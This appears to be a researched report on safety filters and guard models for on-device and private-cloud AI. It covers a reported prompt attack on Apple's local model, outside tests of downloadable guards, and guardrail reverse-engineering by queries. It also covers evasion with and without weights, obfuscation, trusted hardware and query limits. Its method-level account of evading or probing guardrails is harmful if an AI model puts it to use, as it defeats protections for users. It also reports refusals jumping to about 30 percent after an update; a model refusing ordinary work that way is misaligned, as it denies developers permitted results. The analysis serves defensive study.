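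On 15 October 2025, RSAC told Apple about the attack, and it says Apple has since added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. AppleInsider notes that Apple has not publicly described the changes. RSAC gives no success rate for the attack on the updated systems, so outsiders don't know how well the protections work.

The new protections may have made the model refuse more requests. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, a developer reports that refusals rose from almost none to roughly 30 percent of requests after the update. Nothing in the thread connects the rise to the protections, and another change in the update could have caused it.

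It is unclear whether white-box access played a part. As far as RSAC can determine, users and apps cannot read the model's weights on a device. But Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* shows that registered developers could download files of the 2025 language model to train additions to it. They could run the model on their own computers and calculate how it responds, which comes close to white-box access. Apple's page doesn't mention the guard models, and the downloads don't work with version 27 or later of Apple's systems.

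An attacker can deliver a finished attack without the model's weights, because they only need to get some text to the model. An app that summarises emails or web pages makes that easy. Preparing the attack may still require the weights. AppleInsider writes that attackers don't need them, but RSAC doesn't say which model it used to prepare its attack.

### Guard models that anyone may download

Several companies publish guard models that anyone can add to an app or service, though Apple does not offer its own for download. On a phone, a guard has to fit into memory beside the main model and work fast enough that users will put up with the wait. In 2024, Meta released Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 for use on phones. According to Meta's paper, the model is 440 megabytes and takes at most 2.5 seconds to begin its answer on an ordinary Android phone. Checking both a prompt and a reply could add up to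 about five seconds. On Meta's English test, the guard wrongly flagged about 8 percent of harmless items. At that rate, someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a day would see about four false alarms.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is too large for a phone. Even the smaller of its two versions has about 20 billion weights and needs a powerful laptop or a server. The model reads a policy written by whoever runs it, then reasons about whether a text breaks that policy. The operator can change what it blocks by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledged that this approach takes more time and computing power than an ordinary classifier, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate.

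Companies usually test their guards on their own data, so outside tests are more informative. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guards from six organisations on 1,445 prompts covering 21 types of attack. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate, classifying 85.3 percent of the prompts correctly. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, as is common, its 8 billion weights would take up about 4 gigabytes, a lot for a phone that also has to run the main model.

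Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0 percent of the prompts from public test collections, but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. These figures imply that only about one prompt in ten, or roughly 144 in all, was new, but a gap of 57 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. Alibaba may have trained the guard on the public prompts or on similar ones. If so, its score on them is a poor guide to how well it handles new attacks.

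The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell least on new prompts, by 6.5 points. But an attack could make it and one other guard write harmful text instead of blocking it, which is possible because such guards are themselves language models. Young's accuracy figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, so they don't show how often each guard would interrupt an ordinary user.

To save memory on phones, developers round a model's weights, which can also weaken its safety training. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a paper on the safety of small language models, cites LiteLMGuard, a guard designed to protect against the weaknesses that rounding causes. Apple rounds most of its local model's weights to 2 bits, which leaves four possible values for each. After this and Apple's other compression steps, the model's score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on a test of general knowledge and from 85.1 to 82.3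 on following instructions. Apple's comparison does not include a safety test.

### How much the weights add

Zhou and colleagues' test on phone apps showed that having the weights can greatly help attackers. The evidence on guard models is less direct because it comes mainly from attacks that did not use the guards' weights. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested four guards with harmful prompts that an automated attack had developed against another model. When that model was Llama 3.1-8B, about 82 percent of the attacks succeeded against the guards on average.

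Two of the four guards were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, whose weights are public. The other two were moderation services that run on OpenAI's servers, and one, Text Moderation, let through the most prompts of the four. Secret classifiers on servers can therefore fail against attackers who can only submit text. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, since the guards also differ in age, size and the content they are meant to block.

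In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) copied the hidden guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only queries, for less than $85 in fees. The copies had a rule matching rate, which measures how closely a copy follows the original, above 0.92. The study didn't show that the guardrails could be defeated. An attacker could practise on such a copy, but attacks that work on a copy don't always work on the original, as Prokos and colleagues found when they tried to force matches in PhotoDNA and PDQ.

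Another study, *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), compared how closed chat models and chat models with public weights responded to the same 16 attacks. These models refuse harmful requests because of their training, and all the attacks used only queries.

| Share of harmful requests | Closed models | Models with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a harmful answer without an attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
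| It did so without an attack, but not after an attack rewrote the request | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| It did so only after an attack rewrote the request | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| It gave a harmful answer under attack, in total | 26.5% | 36.8% |

Apart from rounding, the last row equals the first row minus the second plus the third. The query attacks produced new harmful answers about equally often in the models with public weights and the closed models. The total is higher for the models with public weights mostly because they gave harmful answers to 15.7 percent of the requests with or without an attack, compared with 6.1 percent for the closed models. This comparison can't show how much an attacker would gain by using the weights, because none of the 16 attacks used them.

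Having a filter's weights may help an attacker less with text than with images. With an image filter's weights, an attacker can calculate how to change each pixel by a tiny amount to get past the filter. With text, the attacker has to replace whole words or characters. Lowd and Meek's results for spam filters also support this, but nobody can say how large the difference is without a direct comparison on the same guard model.

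Publishing a guard's weights helps attackers more when a company runs the guard on its own servers than when the guard runs on a phone, where the owner can already query it without limit or oversight. With the weights, an attacker can test prompts on a private copy and send the company only the finished one. The company never receives the failed attempts, which might have exposed the attacker.

### The case for publishing the weights

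Young could test ten guards under the same conditions because their makers had published them. Outsiders can also test a closed guard by submitting prompts, as CyCraft did with Apple's. But the provider can change a closed guard between tests, and if the guard runs on the provider's servers, the provider may ban accounts that send harmful test prompts. A downloaded guard stays the same, so other researchers can repeat the test.

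Users also differ in what they need a guard to block. Clinic staff have to discuss overdoses and injuries, which a school might want its pupils' chatbot to avoid. Developers on Apple's forum asked for a way to adjust the guardrails, and one was considering downloading another model to handle text that Apple's guardrails rejected. Developers can retrain a guard for their own purpose or language if its weights are published. Apple uses guard models for specific languages, and its June 2026 evaluations covered 25 languages. Speakers of other languages can't add them to Apple's guards, but they can train an open guard if they have enough examples.

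A downloaded guard model also lets people filter conversations without sending them to anyone. If a clinic runs the guard and the chatbot on its own computers, no outside company has logs that a court could order it to keep, as a court ordered OpenAI to do with ChatGPT logs.

An owner who runs both the model and the filter can switch the filter off. An owner with the model's weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. A local filter therefore can't stop an owner who is determined to get harmful output. It is useful to people who want it to work, such as a developer protecting an app's users, a parent setting up a child's computer, or anyone whose assistant reads messages from strangers.

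Apple's guardrails are harder to remove because they are part of the operating system, but a device's owner can use a different model. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. That model has about nine times as many weights as Apple's standard local model. Keeping Apple's guard models secret does little to restrain an owner who can run such a model. The secrecy may do more to protect owners from a stranger who plants instructions in an email, although the stranger can test the email on their own phone.

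## Sealed hardware and private clouds as a third option

A developer who wants to hide a filter's weights without collecting users' content can try to keep the model in sealed hardware on the phone. The developer could instead run it in a private cloud, a group of servers designed so that even the company running them cannot read what they process.

### Locking the model inside the phone

Encrypting the model file is the simplest protection, but the phone has to decrypt it before use, as with Apple's encrypted rule files. The weights are then in the phone's memory, where the owner may be able to read them.

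A tool called MMGuard goes further by tying the model to its app. Without the app's key, the model gives useless answers, and if someone has altered the model, it won't start. Huang and colleagues reported in a 2026 review that MMGuard worked on 37 of the 43 apps its developers tried. But the check runs on the phone, so a determined owner can study and change it.

Obfuscation disguises a model so that it still works but is hard to read. ModelObfuscator, for example, renames parts of the model, hides its weights and inserts extra layers. Zhou and colleagues later showed that an attacker could still recover the model by watching the app run. Their next tool, DynaMO, reduced the weight extraction rate from about 99 percent to 53 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that obfuscation is inherently limited because the disguised model must give the same answers as the original, so it has to assemble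 its real workings at some point while it runs.

A trusted execution environment can keep a model's weights hidden, but it has little memory and often can't easily use the phone's fast AI chips. Some designs therefore put only the most important part of the model inside it. NNSplitter keeps just 0.002 percent of the weights in trusted hardware, and without them the model's accuracy falls to 10 percent. Other designs disguise the remaining weights before sending them to a faster, unprotected chip.

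| Protection | When the model is exposed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model tied to its app (MMGuard) | When the app unlocks it | Startup takes 449 milliseconds longer on average |
| Obfuscation (ModelObfuscator) | While it runs | About 1% slower, about 20% more memory |
| Stronger obfuscation (DynaMO) | While it runs, though less completely | 28% more memory |
| Whole language model in a trusted execution environment (TZ-LLM) | Only if the isolation fails | First word arrives 5 to 28% later, the rest 1 to 5% more slowly |
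| Part of a language model sealed, the rest disguised (ArrowCloak) | The disguised part is always outside the seal | 46% overhead compared with the same design without the disguise |

Sealing a whole model adds less overhead than one might expect, at least in TZ-LLM's tests. Huang and colleagues see deployment as the main obstacle, because developers have to support many combinations of model formats, software and chips, and no widely adopted system on phones handles this for them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that isolation makes attacks harder but that numerous studies have found ways around it.

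The trusted execution environment designs that Huang and colleagues list are all meant to stop model theft. They can also help against evasion by forcing an attacker to rely on queries, but they don't limit how many queries the phone's owner can make.

### One request to a private cloud

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, announced a similar system in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), and Google runs one called Private AI Compute.

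Users may not know when they are using a private cloud. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that a Mac proofreads text locally but sends it to Apple's servers to summarise it. The Mac doesn't tell the user which it is doing, and no setting keeps everything local. They also write that turning on Apple's AI features sends all of a user's emails to the cloud, but their own table lists the Mail app's automatic previews as local.

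Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* and the measurements by Dittmar and colleagues, the request goes through five steps:

1. The phone shows Apple that it is allowed to use the service and receives digital credentials. Apple signs them without seeing their contents, so it can't later connect a credential with the person who received it.
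2. The phone receives a short list of servers, with proof of the software each one runs. This proof, called attestation, is a fingerprint of the software, signed with a key held in the server's hardware. The phone accepts a server only if the fingerprint matches an entry in a public log.
3. The phone encrypts the email so that only those servers can open it. It sends the result through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address from Apple but cannot read the email.
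4. A server decrypts the email, runs the model and returns the summary. Apple's staff cannot log in to the server remotely, and only certain approved measurements can leave it.
5. The server deletes the email. Whenever it restarts, it also discards the keys to its storage, which makes anything left there unreadable.

In the fourth step, the email exists in readable form inside Apple's server. This is the main difference from end-to-end encryption.

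WhatsApp's version follows much the same steps on AMD processors and NVIDIA AI chips. The internet company Cloudflare keeps the public log, and another, Fastly, runs the relay. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), some content can leave the sealed servers. To search the web, the AI sends Meta up to five readable queries per prompt, each at most 100 characters long, and Meta passes them to a search company. The queries do not carry the user's identity, and users can turn searching off.

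Google's system differs in the second step. The phone relies on a fixed encryption key, and a central Google system checks the servers' software before letting them use the matching key to read requests. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. The review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still get at the data. The reviewers consider this unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware could add a hidden way to copy data out.

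That argument applies equally to Apple's own chips. Meta buys its processors from other companies, so it would need their help or a flaw in their products. According to its white paper, Meta's design does not try to prevent collusion with those suppliers.

### What outsiders can verify

Apple publishes the software for every version of its servers and gives researchers a tool for running it on a Mac. But it has released only part of the source code, and researchers can't rebuild the programs from that code to check that they match the published software. Dittmar and colleagues therefore reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and tested how the servers responded.

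The devices used the protocol Apple had described, but the servers were less strict than Apple's documentation suggested. They accepted credentials meant for a single use between two and five times. They also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code, so reading the code alone would have been misleading. Neither problem exposed anyone's requests.

A third finding, which has more to do with privacy, is that Apple's credentials contain an extra value that could reveal which requests came from the same device. Apple limits the risk by giving only the server that processes the request all the pieces needed to link it to others. Dittmar and colleagues reported their findings to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

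Deletion is harder to verify from outside. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests, but one would expect that result whether Apple's servers deleted the requests or stored them and never used them. The published software is better evidence because researchers can search it for anything that keeps data.

Meta promises to let eligible researchers inspect its code, but it keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private. The public log also contains fingerprints of the models and instructions, so outsiders can tell that Meta has changed a model, but not what it changed.

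Paid reviews fill some of the gaps. NCC Group (2025) examined WhatsApp's message summaries, mainly by reading source code, and warned that no such review could be exhaustive. The review of Google's system took 100 working days but did not cover the AMD-based platform it runs on. In November 2025 Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the proof its servers exchange with users' devices.

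### Which filters run in private clouds

Google already runs safety filters on sealed servers. After the model has written an answer, a separate group of these servers checks that the answer follows Google's policies and does not include copyrighted material. WhatsApp's system also loads what Meta calls integrity models, along with thresholds and a database for them, though Meta doesn't explain what they look for. Dittmar and colleagues mention that Apple's AI has filters similar to those of other models, but don't say whether they run on the phone or in the cloud.

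These filters check what people ask an AI and what it answers. The nudity filters on phones and Chrome's scam check do not use private clouds. OpenAI has only announced plans to check conversations that it could not read itself.

A messaging company could send incoming pictures to a private cloud to check them for nudity. Senders could no longer extract the filter from a phone, and the company could use a larger and perhaps more accurate model. But every picture would have to leave the phone in a form the server could open, and the filter would stop working without an internet connection. For a filter small enough to run on the phone, the main benefit would be keeping its weights secret.

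### Limiting queries without keeping records

Private clouds can also limit how often someone queries the filter. Dittmar and colleagues found that one of Apple's longer-lasting credentials allowed about 1,000 requests a day. In one case, Apple blocked a credential for a month or two after 400 requests in a day. An attack of 261,000 queries, like Lowd and Meek's on one kind of spam filter, might take about seven hours on a phone but would take almost nine months at 1,000 requests a day. Apple's limit is looser than it appears, though, because Dittmar and colleagues could get six such credentials with one device before Apple stopped issuing them.

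The user still sees whether the system answers or refuses, so an attacker can still use the filter as an oracle to test inputs. The operator of an ordinary server can watch for patterns of probing, but a private cloud hides from its operator most of the information this requires.

WhatsApp's servers keep no record of earlier requests, so they can't detect a thousand nearly identical ones. Meta has also tried to hide the classifiers' verdicts from itself, even disguising the amount of data that passes to and from them. This means it can't count how many of a person's requests the filter flagged, so an attacker doesn't face the risk that flagged queries carry on an ordinary server.

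A provider could let the sealed servers keep requests for an hour and check them for signs of probing. This would make attacks harder, but the provider could no longer promise that no request data remains after the answer is sent. Apple could instead act against abuse using the device's longer-lasting credential, which each encrypted request includes, though it says it doesn't currently do so.

### Weaknesses in trusted hardware

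If trusted hardware fails, it can expose the filter's weights and the content being checked. The danger is greater on a phone, because an attacker can buy one and work on it at home for as long as they like. To attack a server's hardware directly, they usually need access to a data centre.

A 2025 study by Pengli Wang and colleagues found a weakness in phone-based designs that keep part of a language model in sealed hardware and disguise the rest. According to Huang and colleagues, the disguise can leave the direction of groups of weights recognisable, which helps an attacker recover the original weights. Wang and colleagues developed ArrowCloak to fix this, but its better disguise adds overhead.

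Meta acknowledges that researchers have, under certain circumstances, bypassed the protections of trusted server hardware from the host machine. AMD does not promise protection against some attacks of this kind, including those that infer secrets from the traces a program leaves in the processor's shared memory cache. Meta says careful software design can reduce the risk.

A different weakness is that the NVIDIA chips in WhatsApp's system do not encrypt their main memory or the links between chips. Meta argues that the chips' packaging and high speeds make interception difficult, and that nobody sells equipment for listening in on the links. The last point is weak because such equipment could appear later, but NVIDIA's newer chips can encrypt the links. Meta says it would consider turning Private Processing off if a flaw undermined its privacy promises and no fix was close.

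Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* also says that the company will not rely on trusted hardware alone. In June 2026 Apple announced that some of its AI requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple keeps a public record of every machine, and for the most sensitive components it requires proof based on hardware from at least two independent suppliers. It was still phasing in the full protections during that summer's test period.

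Anderson and colleagues also found a weakness in the relay that hides users' network addresses from Google's servers. Under particular conditions, someone who measured the timing of requests might be able to identify the person who sent them. The researchers rated this weakness as hard to exploit. Google called the risk theoretical and said it would be difficult to match a request to a person because so many people use the system at once.

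### Computing on encrypted content

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the user can open. A provider could use it to keep its filter on a server without seeing the pictures it checks, so users would not have to trust the server's hardware with readable content.

Anderson and colleagues write that the best methods are still "many orders of magnitude" from being efficient enough for large AI models. They also reject a related approach, in which several independent companies would split the computation so that no single company could see the content. These techniques can handle simple tasks like creating a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

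A small nudity classifier needs much less computation than a language model, so it might become practical sooner. Apple's private photo matching had an even simpler task, comparing codes with a list. But even a fast system would still give attackers an oracle, because the user decrypts and sees the verdict. The provider could limit the number of queries but could not tell whether they looked like an attack.

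### Replacing the model

A provider can also accept that attackers will read the model and try to replace the model before they benefit. Meta is testing this approach with Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp filter that checks messages from people who are not in the user's contacts. The filter runs on the phone and warns only the recipient. Meta lets outside researchers examine the weights to confirm that the model looks only for scams, and it can replace the model without updating the whole app.

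Each phone checks a new model against a public log before using it, so Meta can't secretly give one person a different filter. To help Meta learn whether an update works, the phones send only counts of warnings and of how users responded to them. Trusted hardware combines the counts and adds random noise before Meta sees the totals. Meta gets some information about false alarms this way without reading the messages. Apple lacks such information for the guardrails on its local language model.

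A scammer who uses WhatsApp receives the new model too, so an update is most useful if it stops existing attacks and makes new ones slow to develop. Evidence that updates stop existing attacks is encouraging but limited. After being retrained on some of Miao and colleagues' altered phishing pages, Chrome's image classifier caught the rest. But Miao and colleagues did not test the same pages against a series of ordinary updates.

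Attack methods may stay effective longer than individual altered pages. The 2016 method still worked on Chrome's older phishing classifier about seven years later. Miao and colleagues' method takes minutes per page, so if it also worked on each new version of the classifier, even daily updates would leave phishers plenty of time. With a private cloud, attackers would at least not receive the new weights.
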